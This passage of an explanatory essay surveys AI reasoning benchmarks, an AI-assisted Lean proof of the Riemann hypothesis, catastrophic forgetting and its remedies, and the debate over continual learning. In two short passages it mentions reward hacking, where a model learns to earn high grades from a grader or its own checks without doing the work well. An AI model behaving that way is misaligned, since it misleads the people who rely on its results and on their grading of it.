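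The mistake about River Crossing is serious, but it doesn't account for all the models' failures. Lawsen concedes that most of them failed the Tower of Hanoi before nine discs, well within the token limit, and that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have remembered it. Nor do his objections address the most awkward result, that Claude 3.7 made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after four moves of River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of River Crossing at that size. If so, the model relied on familiarity more than its defenders acknowledged.

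The dispute confused whether a model can write out a thousand moves without a slip with whether it can find a method for an unfamiliar problem. A model that can write and run a program doesn't need to write out the moves itself, much as an accountant doesn't need to add up long columns by hand. Neither the Apple team nor Lawsen tested well whether models can find new methods, because all four puzzles are old ones.

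### Problems without a known answer

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, came closer to testing that. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems with definite answers, though somebody already knew the answer to each one. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the test saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

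Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which sets a tight limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. On 12 August 2026, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had made progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis itself. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that he used an unreleased version of Claude.

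The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the checks. Separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the agreed statement of the hypothesis, because a correct proof of a different statement would not prove the hypothesis. An independent rebuild reproduced the proof byte for byte, several checking programs accepted it, and it rests only on Lean's standard axioms. The Lean community declared "full confidence" in the result the next day, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

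Claude could not have done its part in this by replaying a solution from its training data, because there was none to replay. Imitation in a looser sense is harder to rule out. Perhaps Claude tried many combinations of familiar moves and the checker rejected the bad ones. But much of human mathematics also consists of familiar moves in a new order, so the sceptic has to explain why this kind of imitation falls short of reasoning.

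Alpöge's contribution also limits the conclusion. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of his own account, he chose the direction, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a model can do with an expert directing it, but weaker evidence of what it would do alone.

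### One model, two scores

Language models have read a great deal of mathematics. The ARC-AGI tests are designed to remove that advantage by using puzzles that people find easy and that depend on very little prior knowledge. On the first set, two people scored 97% and 98%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers kept only tasks for the second set that at least two untrained members of the public had solved. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it, and is scored on how few actions this takes compared with people.

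Models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. OpenAI was puzzled when its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%, because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to the harness, the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes its moves back. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a running summary, and Sol's score on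 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with a test on which its models did badly. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways itself and reported the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning state kept |
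|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns used the same weights, so differences in what the model had learned can't explain the gap. Under the standard harness, Astra generally did better with more reasoning effort, presumably because it had to reconstruct so much at every turn. When it had access to its earlier work, extra effort made almost no difference. The cost at maximum effort also fell, from $26,100 to about $17,300. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra reached 96.7%, which suggests that much of the gain came from better handling of long histories and not just from the saved reasoning.

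Memory alone doesn't explain Astra's success. Sol had similar help and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. Astra had also become better at working out unfamiliar rules. When it kept its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, reasoning that a machine might finish a game but would need far more exploration to do it.

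Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and the order of moves to make. In a further trial, where it could run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. This partly answers the doubt that a model solving the Tower of Hanoi may just be remembering the textbook program, because Astra had to discover the rules of these games and had no textbook program to remember.

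ARC Prize will keep publishing both scores. It thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Deciding that is a real skill, and Astra is evidently not very good at it. But the higher score is a better measure of whether Astra can reason its way through a new game, because the lower score also depends on how well it chooses what to remember between moves.

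### Judgement, and other things without an answer key

All these successes came on tasks where a program can check the result, whether a FrontierMath answer, a Lean proof or a completed game. Reinforcement learning works best where such checks exist, so models might become superb at whatever people can score automatically and stay mediocre at the rest, which includes much of what professionals do. An AI accountant, for example, can confirm by calculation that two ledgers agree, but no answer key exists for judging whether a baker's cash payments look odd enough to mention.

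Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that AI might become "extremely good at everything that people put into a benchmark" while a gap remained between training environments and real work. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, agreed. He said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make anyone a hundred times more productive, because people get held up wherever the model is weak, for example where it has poor judgement or can't check its own work well enough. He also said that people repeatedly hail a new model as AGI, then find it rather dumb a month later.

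Both were answering a question that asked them to imagine failure, and neither offered measurements. Millidge called his scenario unlikely and said reinforcement learning already generalises in practice.

Astra's other results are uneven, but not quite in the way this objection predicts. The AGI Society lists scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working from a command line) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests aren't really comparable, since the designers choose how hard to make each one. But a program can usually check whether a computer task succeeded, so a lack of automatic checks can't be the whole reason Astra scored lower on these tests. Long chores in messy software may be difficult in ways that compact mathematical problems are not.

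Writing fits the objection better. In *AI #196*, a late November 2026 installment of his weekly newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) called AI systems "remarkably bad" at it. That's one reader's opinion, although he reads a great deal of their output. The Riemann proof has a similar weakness. It was about 17 million lines of code, or 250,000 pages, with no paper to explain it. Lean accepts any valid proof, so the checking didn't favour a short or illuminating one. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6%. The remaining work is to help mathematicians understand why the hypothesis is true, and computers can't yet measure that as they can count lines.

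However, the line between checkable and uncheckable work is somewhat blurry. Training on final answers also teaches a model some judgement, because it earns no reward if it keeps choosing hopeless approaches. In mathematics, for example, a model can develop taste in which lemma to try next without anyone grading those choices directly. The method works less well when the outcome takes years to appear or people disagree about what counts as success, as when a laboratory chooses a research direction. Developers can have another model grade such work, but the trained model may then learn to get high grades without doing the work well, which is a form of reward hacking.

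Models can also find faults in arguments without a formal checker. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another mathematician's draft, written without AI, that claimed a more general result. Vakil said that within hours, readers using several AI models had reported problems in it. One case doesn't establish how often such reports are right, and models may find faults more easily in someone else's proof than in their own.

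The least settled part of the dispute is how far skill carries over from training tasks to other tasks. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 math word problems with one extra clause. It got slightly better at problems with one extra clause and worse at problems with two. They inferred that more training data would not improve reasoning. Small models trained on a single format may well behave like that, but the result did not predict well how larger models would perform after reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. Astra's success on unfamiliar games is better evidence of transfer, although ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. We still lack a comparable test for work where success is a matter of opinion.

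### Solved, worked around or redefined?

Nobody has solved reasoning in the strict sense of having a method that removes the errors and an explanation of why it works. Developers have reduced the problem enough, at least in mathematics, that models contribute to results nobody had been able to reach. The improvement came partly from better training and partly from workarounds. Writing out intermediate steps makes up for the limited computation behind each token, and the proof checker Lean catches slips that would otherwise ruin a long proof.

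The meaning of "reasoning" has also shifted somewhat. Mirzadeh and colleagues define it as a process that uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The Riemann proof had a new goal and consists entirely of logical steps, so the work that produced it appears to qualify. A sceptic can reply that the definition concerns what happens inside the model, which may still be only pattern-matching. The sceptic may be right, but the claim then no longer predicts anything the model will fail to do. Engineers did not have to solve "genuine" reasoning in that inner sense before AI could do hard intellectual work. Whether they must solve it before AI can do the full range of human cognitive work is still open, because much of that work depends on judgement that nobody has measured well.

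It would be rash to expect the other barriers to be overcome in the same way. People cite reasoning as a precedent because that barrier was overcome, and they leave out the ones that weren't. Reasoning also had unusual advantages, since pretrained models could already do it a little, developers had a vast supply of problems with known answers, and checking an attempt took almost no effort. A robot learning to carry soup, by contrast, makes real spills as it practises. Alignment concerns what a system does when nobody can check, and training on checkable answers gives no direct signal there. Interpretability has no agreed set of correct answers.

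Memory is a mixed case because developers can easily test whether a model recalls something it learned last week, but getting it to retain new knowledge without damaging what it already knows is harder than grading arithmetic. Astra could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game faster than most people, but its score fell by more than a third when the software stopped saving its reasoning between moves.

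## Why do trained models not keep learning, and what is used instead?

Astra depended on the software to save its reasoning because its weights did not change during the games. Developers could let a model's weights keep changing after release, but they mostly don't, because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem since 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting.

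### How new learning overwrites old

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and always predicts that a kilo of flour costs £w. Supplier A charges £2 and supplier B charges £6. Training on A's invoices brings w to 2. We then train on B's invoices alone, and each step closes half the gap between w and 6.

| Training on B | w | Error on A's price | Error on B's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | £0 | £4 |
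| After step 1 | 4 | £2 | £2 |
| After step 2 | 5 | £3 | £1 |
| After step 3 | 5.5 | £3.50 | £0.50 |

The training data no longer mention supplier A, so nothing keeps the error on A's price from growing.

This model is too small to hold two prices, but a bigger one can fail in the same way. Add a second weight, v, that counts only for supplier B, so that the model predicts w for A and w + v for B. Setting w to 2 and v to 4 would get both prices right. But if training on B starts with w at 2 and v at 0, both weights contribute equally to the £4 error, so training raises each by 2. The model is then right about B but £2 too high for A. Training on both suppliers' invoices shuffled together would have got both prices right. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) makes the same point about real networks, which can often learn several tasks together but not one after another.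 Pretraining largely avoids the problem because it mixes text on every subject.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that language models forget too. Luo and colleagues gave models of 1 to 7 billion weights several rounds of further training, and the models got worse at reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge. Within that range, the larger models lost more. Tests with a benchmark called TRACE showed that training on new tasks also weakened a model's safety training. Zheng and colleagues found that some of this damage is less serious than it looks, because part of the lost ability was still in the network and could be recovered.

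If we never changed w, the model would keep supplier A's price but never learn B's. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (being able to learn new ones).

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, whether or not it can still do its old tasks. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In the flour example, w would hardly move when a third supplier charged £9, no matter how many of that supplier's invoices the model was trained on.

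Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that networks trained with standard methods can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. As their networks learned one task after another, they gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network, which has very few layers. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks. A network can lose plasticity when some of its units come to output zero for every input. No error signal then reaches their weights, so further training can't revive them.

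Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets selected parts of the network to fresh starting values during ordinary training. It preserved plasticity in their image experiments and in a preliminary test with reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with Sutton, who worked on the study, quotes him as saying that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. But the experiments measured how well networks learned new tasks, and resetting some parts of a network doesn't by itself protect what the other parts have learned.

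### Training without forgetting

The simplest remedy is replay, in which developers mix some of the old training data into the new. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe by Ibrahim and colleagues that adds a small share of the original text and temporarily increases the size of the training steps. With it, models of 405 million and 10 billion weights learned new bodies of text and got almost no worse on the old ones.

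Replay requires developers to keep the old data and pay to process it again. Erden argues that this becomes impractical for a system that learns over a long life, because the amount of data to replay keeps growing. The objection is fairly weak for occasional large updates, since Ibrahim found that replaying a small sample of old text was enough. It is stronger for a model meant to learn from each day's work, particularly if that work involves customers' records that the developer may not be allowed to keep.

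Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), doesn't need the old data. It makes changing a weight costly in proportion to how much the old task depends on it. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

θ stands for all the weights and θᵢ for a single weight. L_B(θ) is the ordinary error on task B. The sum over all weights is the penalty for disturbing task A. aᵢ is the weight's value at the end of training on task A, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from it. Fᵢ is the weight's importance to task A, and is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. λ sets how much remembering A matters compared with learning B. Researchers estimate Fᵢ from a sample of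 task A's data, and 200 examples were enough in the image experiments of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020).

In the flour model with two weights, A's price doesn't depend on v, so v has zero importance and can change freely. The penalty holds w at 2, v rises to 4, and the model gets both prices right. In the model with one weight, the penalty can only produce a compromise between the two prices. If λF/2 equals 1, w settles at 4, so the model's price is £2 wrong for both suppliers.

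The method stores two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance. It also needs to know when one task ends and the next begins, which is seldom clear in the real world. Because it scores each weight separately, it can underestimate the harm of changing two weights together. And as tasks accumulate, more weights become important to at least one of them, leaving fewer free for learning new tasks.

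Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. One grid of weights in a language model might measure 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain only 65,536 numbers. Developers can get the original model back by removing the addition. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, compares LoRA to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. That works for small corrections, but it would take an absurd number of notes to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

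LoRA also doesn't settle how a model should learn several tasks in sequence. If the same small set of weights is trained on each task in turn, the model can forget earlier tasks, like any other network. If each task gets its own set, something has to choose the right one for each input, and what the model learns in one set doesn't help it in another. Researchers have tried routing inputs to different sets, or keeping the changes for different tasks from overlapping.

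How a model gets its training examples also affects how much it forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose work Hou's survey covers, found that a model forgets more when training moves its answers on the new task further from those it would have given before. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. Training the model to copy solutions from elsewhere can move it much further.

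Developers mostly train a new version every so often and release it with fixed weights. Ibrahim's recipe needs only a small share of the old text, so Transformer overstates the retraining needed when it describes this as retraining on everything the model had already learned plus the new material. But periodic training is still slow and centralised. A new version may know about this year's tax rules, but it won't know that the bakery's owner records the van twice unless somebody puts that in the training data. Developers also have a reason to keep the weights fixed between versions, because malicious users could teach a model to be racist if it updated itself on every user's feedback.

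### Keeping the lessons outside the weights

The alternative is to leave the weights alone and put what the model needs into its input. The crudest way is to keep everything in the input. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, and several other models accept a million or more. Standard language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Models also use some parts of a long input better than others. Hou and colleagues conclude that even a very long input is limited by its maximum length and by how much of it the model can use well.

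Software can postpone the first limit by replacing old material with a summary, as OpenAI did in its ARC experiments. Whoever writes the summary must leave things out and guess what will matter later. Hou and colleagues give the example of a model undoing a hard-won improvement because the summary omitted the reason for it.

Retrieval keeps the full documents in a database outside the model. When a question arrives, a search program finds the passages that look most relevant and adds them to the input. The database can be far larger than any input, and its owner can correct an entry without any training. But the model receives only what the search finds. Hou and colleagues warn that as the database grows, outdated and low-quality entries pile up and crowd out the useful ones, so these systems also need some way of forgetting. One of them, MemoryBank, lets entries fade over time unless they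 prove important.

In most retrieval systems, people supply the documents. A model can also write its own memory files, which is the substitute closest to learning on the job. After a correction, the AI accountant might write "the owner tends to record the van twice, so check for duplicates" and read the note before its next session. Memory files can also hold working programs. Voyager, an agent that writes code, saves its programs and reuses them in later tasks, so it gains skills although its weights stay the same.

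Notes are easy to write, and people can read and correct them. They work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing which of the bakery's payments look odd. They can also preserve mistakes, because a model that writes down a wrong conclusion will read it again next time and may build on it. Hou and colleagues add that people, rather than models, do much of the work of improving these systems, by editing the instruction files and adding tools. They think this approach provides some of the benefits of continual learning without being continual learning. Researchers disagree about whether a general system needs more.

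### Networks that update themselves in use

Some researchers have instead redesigned the network so that part of it keeps learning while the rest stays fixed. The best-known design is Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, developed at Google. It combines ordinary attention over a limited stretch of recent text with a small extra network that serves as long-term memory. As the model reads, it trains this memory network to associate pieces of the text with one another. The more surprising a token is, meaning the worse the memory network predicted it, the more its weights change. The rule is

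Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ, where Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

M stands for the memory network's weights, x for the new token and t for its position in the text. The last term, with ∇ℓ, is a normal training step that reduces the prediction error, and θ (here a single number) sets its size. If α and η are both zero, the rule does only this step, like the training steps in the flour example. A positive η carries over some of the previous surprise, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising moment. A positive α makes old memories fade to free up room, and an α of 1 erases them all. The model learns in advance how to set these three numbers for each token.

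Behrouz and colleagues built Titans models with 170 million to 760 million weights. The best 760-million-weight model averaged 52.5% on a set of common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a standard attention network of the same size. Titans also did well at finding a fact hidden in a long text. On BABILong, a test that requires combining facts scattered through a very long document, a small Titans model beat GPT-4, but only the Titans model had been trained for the test.

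Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version of Titans for *Titans Revisited* because Google had not released the code. The memory made the model better than the same design without it, but Titans didn't always beat established models, mainly because it reads text in separate chunks. To test whether Titans could learn from new material after training, they froze the main network and let only the memory update on a large set of news articles. Accuracy barely changed after 50 passes. They suspect that the frozen network couldn't use what the memory had stored. Their results are weak evidence against the original paper, since their models were small and read only 32 to 128 tokens at a time. But they tested continual learning directly, which most of the original tests did not.

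Later in 2025, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues extended the idea in *Nested Learning*. In a standard network, attention responds to every new token, while the blocks that hold long-term knowledge do not change during use. They replaced these two extremes with a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones retain information longer and can sometimes restore what a fast block has lost. Their model Hope combines these blocks with a version of Titans that learns how to change its own update rule. They trained Hope from scratch with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, and added the blocks to existing Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights.

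In the most relevant test, models had to learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input. Ordinary models that studied the languages one after the other scored much lower than when they learned each one separately. A version of Hope with three additional memory levels almost matched the scores of an ordinary model that learned each language alone. The adapted Llama models also beat other continual-learning methods, including elastic weight consolidation, at sorting text into a growing set of categories.

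Hope is much weaker at recalling exact details. In the following tests, the models had to find information hidden in 16,000 tokens of text.

| Task | Standard attention network | Titans | Hope | Hope with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a long random code | 40.8% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Find one entry among similar ones | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 60.8% |
| Answer several queries | 29.8% | 9.4% | 14.2% | 30.6% |
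| List every value under one label | 21.5% | 8.2% | 11.4% | 24.8% |

We should expect this gap, because Titans and Hope compress the text into a fixed number of weights and lose details, while attention keeps the whole text available. Replacing Hope's version of Titans with full attention closes the gap, but also brings back the heavy computation that attention needs for long inputs.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The improvement on the two-language test was larger than that, although two languages are a very short sequence. Liu's other criticisms are harder to answer. People still prepare the data for these systems, whereas a person at work has to notice what is worth learning and figure out what problem it helps with. It is also difficult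 to tell which part caused a mistake when several are learning at once. The roboticist Chris Paxton said that Hope seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks", given that Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights.

Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting "is not 'solved' in general". When an investor asked Behrouz whether his results were enough for continual learning, he said they might be, "but I doubt that". He and his colleagues regard forgetting as a natural result of compression, because a network of limited size must lose something to make room. They and Erden, who holds that lack of capacity isn't the cause, can both be right. A large network that forgets its first task while learning its second usually had room for both, but one that learns for decades will eventually run out of room, however well it is trained.

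### Larger models in 2026

Titans and Hope need a new design or extensive extra training, so trying them on a large model takes a lot of computing resources. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a less demanding method. They let one grid of weights in some blocks of an existing 4-billion-weight model, Qwen3-4B, change as the model processed text. Updating after every token would be slow, so the method works best when it updates once every 512 to 1,024 tokens. After some additional training, the model did better on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also confines the changes to a small set of weights. According to that paper, changing more of the network would take too many computing resources in a large model.

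However, such memories normally last for only one text. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from the pretrained weights, which stay fixed throughout. An AI accountant built this way could better remember the start of a very long set of accounts, but it would not remember what it had learned when it began the next client's accounts, or the same client's the next year.

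*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported changes that do last. The researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, a set of graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model looked for the cause of its errors and edited the weights directly, without any training. One edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it hadn't seen, and the work took hours on a single graphics processor. Its accuracy only rose over its first eight sessions. A 2-billion-weight model from the same family made no edit, so the ability may depend on size.

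That is a much larger model than Hope, and its improvement carries over to later conversations. But the model needed graded answers to find its errors, which an accountant's daily work seldom provides. Each new edit also replaced the previous one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could retain many separate lessons this way, such as the habits of each bakery it works for.

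## Can a system be generally capable without learning on the job?

The best-known argument that a system must learn on the job to be generally capable comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. These are short, text-only tasks that ought to suit a language model, but in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) he rated the models five out of ten on them. He blames the low score on the models' inability to improve with practice.

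### The argument from practice

Patel thinks employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements. His editors became very good because they noticed what the audience responded to and what excited him, and adjusted how they worked. Nobody had to design a training course for each part of their job.

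Models improve this way only within a session. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites the paragraph himself and shows the model what he wanted. After that it starts to make good suggestions, but it loses what it learned about his style when the session ends.

Patel uses the saxophone to explain why he thinks written notes cannot make up for a model's inability to learn on the job. A child learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt. The teacher sends her away at her first mistake and writes detailed notes on what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no student will play well just from reading them. Patel argues that users can teach a model only in this way, because it starts each session with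 no memory of earlier ones.

Developers could train the model for a particular job, but somebody would have to build practice tasks and a grader for each part of it. In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute that, but he argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next task is something else, so building a training pipeline for each laboratory and task would never be worthwhile.

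If all this is right, a model can be smarter than most employees and still not replace them. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had told him that companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years even if progress stalled.

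The saxophone analogy is the weakest part of the argument, because breath control is hard to put into words and much office work already consists of words. A pretrained model is also more like an experienced musician new to the band than a beginner, and a page of notes can help such a musician a great deal. But Patel's own tasks were all text, and adjusting his prompts still didn't bring the models up to the standard of his staff.

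Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, so that after six months an AI video editor would understand his channel as well as a human editor would. By his dates, an AI will probably manage a week of messy office work several years before it can learn on the job.

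In December Patel applied the argument to the AI companies, which were paying for simulated workplaces where models could practise using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He wrote that this training is pointless if a model that learns like a person is near, because that model will pick up Excel at work as new employees do. If no such model is near, he argued, AGI isn't near either. He accepts that it makes sense to train a model once on common tools, so that each copy doesn't have to learn them separately. But he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

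This spending shows at most that the companies weren't counting on a human-like learner within a year or two. A company that doesn't know whether such a learner is two years away or eight still has products to sell in the meantime, and trained skills would also give the learner a head start.

### Would more context be enough?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in his newsletter Interconnects that Patel was asking models to resemble people, which they don't need to do. Models already reason differently from people, and he expected systems built around them to learn differently too. He called the difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" because a model given only a prompt lacks the context an editor gains from months of messages and remarks about what works. Everything Lambert had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens,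 by GPT-5 Pro's estimate. Some existing models could read all of that at once, but he had never tried it. He expected better ways of managing such context in 2026 and, in 2027, models that used it so well that they would seem to adapt quickly and users couldn't distinguish the result from continual learning.

Mowshowitz makes a similar reply in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. If a few corrected paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, he could start every session with a file of them. The saxophone teacher also has more options than Patel suggests. She can send in the same student, in the same state, as often as she likes, with a huge set of notes and any tools she builds. Mowshowitz adds that many employees cost their firms money for years before they become profitable, and hardly anyone has put that much effort into fitting a model to one job. A hundred hours is about two and a half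 working weeks, and Patel would probably give a new editor longer. But a new editor mostly improves on her own, whereas Patel had to do the improving for the model.

The forum post *When Memories Get Good* (2026) reports that models' written memories have been getting more useful. Earlier models tended to bring up their notes where they weren't relevant, and Kimi K2.5 still did. The post predicts that steady improvement of this kind will make a simple form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without any theoretical breakthrough.

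Anthropic's leaders were even more confident. Transformer reports that in August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was another problem "that is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Both men may well have known things that outsiders didn't, but they didn't describe the evidence in these statements, and their company benefits from confidence in its progress. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued more generally that a limitation like this one holds until somebody discovers "a magic trick", as happened when developers applied reinforcement learning to chains of thought. But that trick needed answers that could be checked, and an employer's preferences don't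 provide them.

### A difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, accepts more of Patel's case. In a comment on the June essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he agreed that learning on the job is very useful and doubted that models would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he rejected the idea that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from how people learn. He suggested that people at work learn mostly by noticing, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. A company could train a model on the same signals.

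Greenblatt says this works badly at present because models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from each attempt, which is called sample efficiency. Their judgment is especially a problem once training rewards them for passing their own checks, because that invites reward hacking. As an example of sample efficiency, if the bakery's owner complains once that the van appears twice in the accounts, a good bookkeeper won't repeat the mistake and will also check whether the ovens were entered twice. A model might need hundreds of such complaints, more than the owner would tolerate. Greenblatt calls these gaps quantitative and thinks both are shrinking.

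He also calculates how valuable better sample efficiency would be. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, and he expected developers to soon use 10²⁷ operations in a single training run.

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

One training run would therefore use as much computation as 3,300 human lifetimes. If we count a lifetime as 30 years of learning, each year takes 10²² operations and the run would cover 100,000 years. A system that learned as much from each experience as the most capable people do, with no more computation, could spend those years in every profession and combine all the lessons in one set of weights. Greenblatt concludes that such a system would give developers vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. Since developers don't have vastly superhuman AI, either models learn less from each experience than these people do or they need far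 more computation to learn as much.

The conclusion depends on a rough estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain performs a thousand times more operations than he assumes, the run equals only about three lifetimes, which might produce one very experienced colleague. A learner also needs experience with useful feedback, and somebody would have to supply 100,000 years of it, presumably by putting many copies to work at once.

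Greenblatt's figures imply that human-like learning would do far more than turn today's models into competent employees, though Patel's argument can make it sound like the last thing needed for that. Developers might therefore reach general capability before they achieve human-like learning, using systems that learn much less efficiently than people. They can make up for the inefficiency with more practice, because one model can practise a task millions of times and every copy then has the skill. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research fully before it matches the best people at learning on the job.

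He also doubted that a lack of learning on the job held models back at most useful tasks. In 2025 they could not match software engineers who had three hours for a task, and he thought this was usually because the models were bad at working independently or got confused. He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast chores, if anyone offered it as an easy product. In a later post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

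### Testing whether models learn from experience

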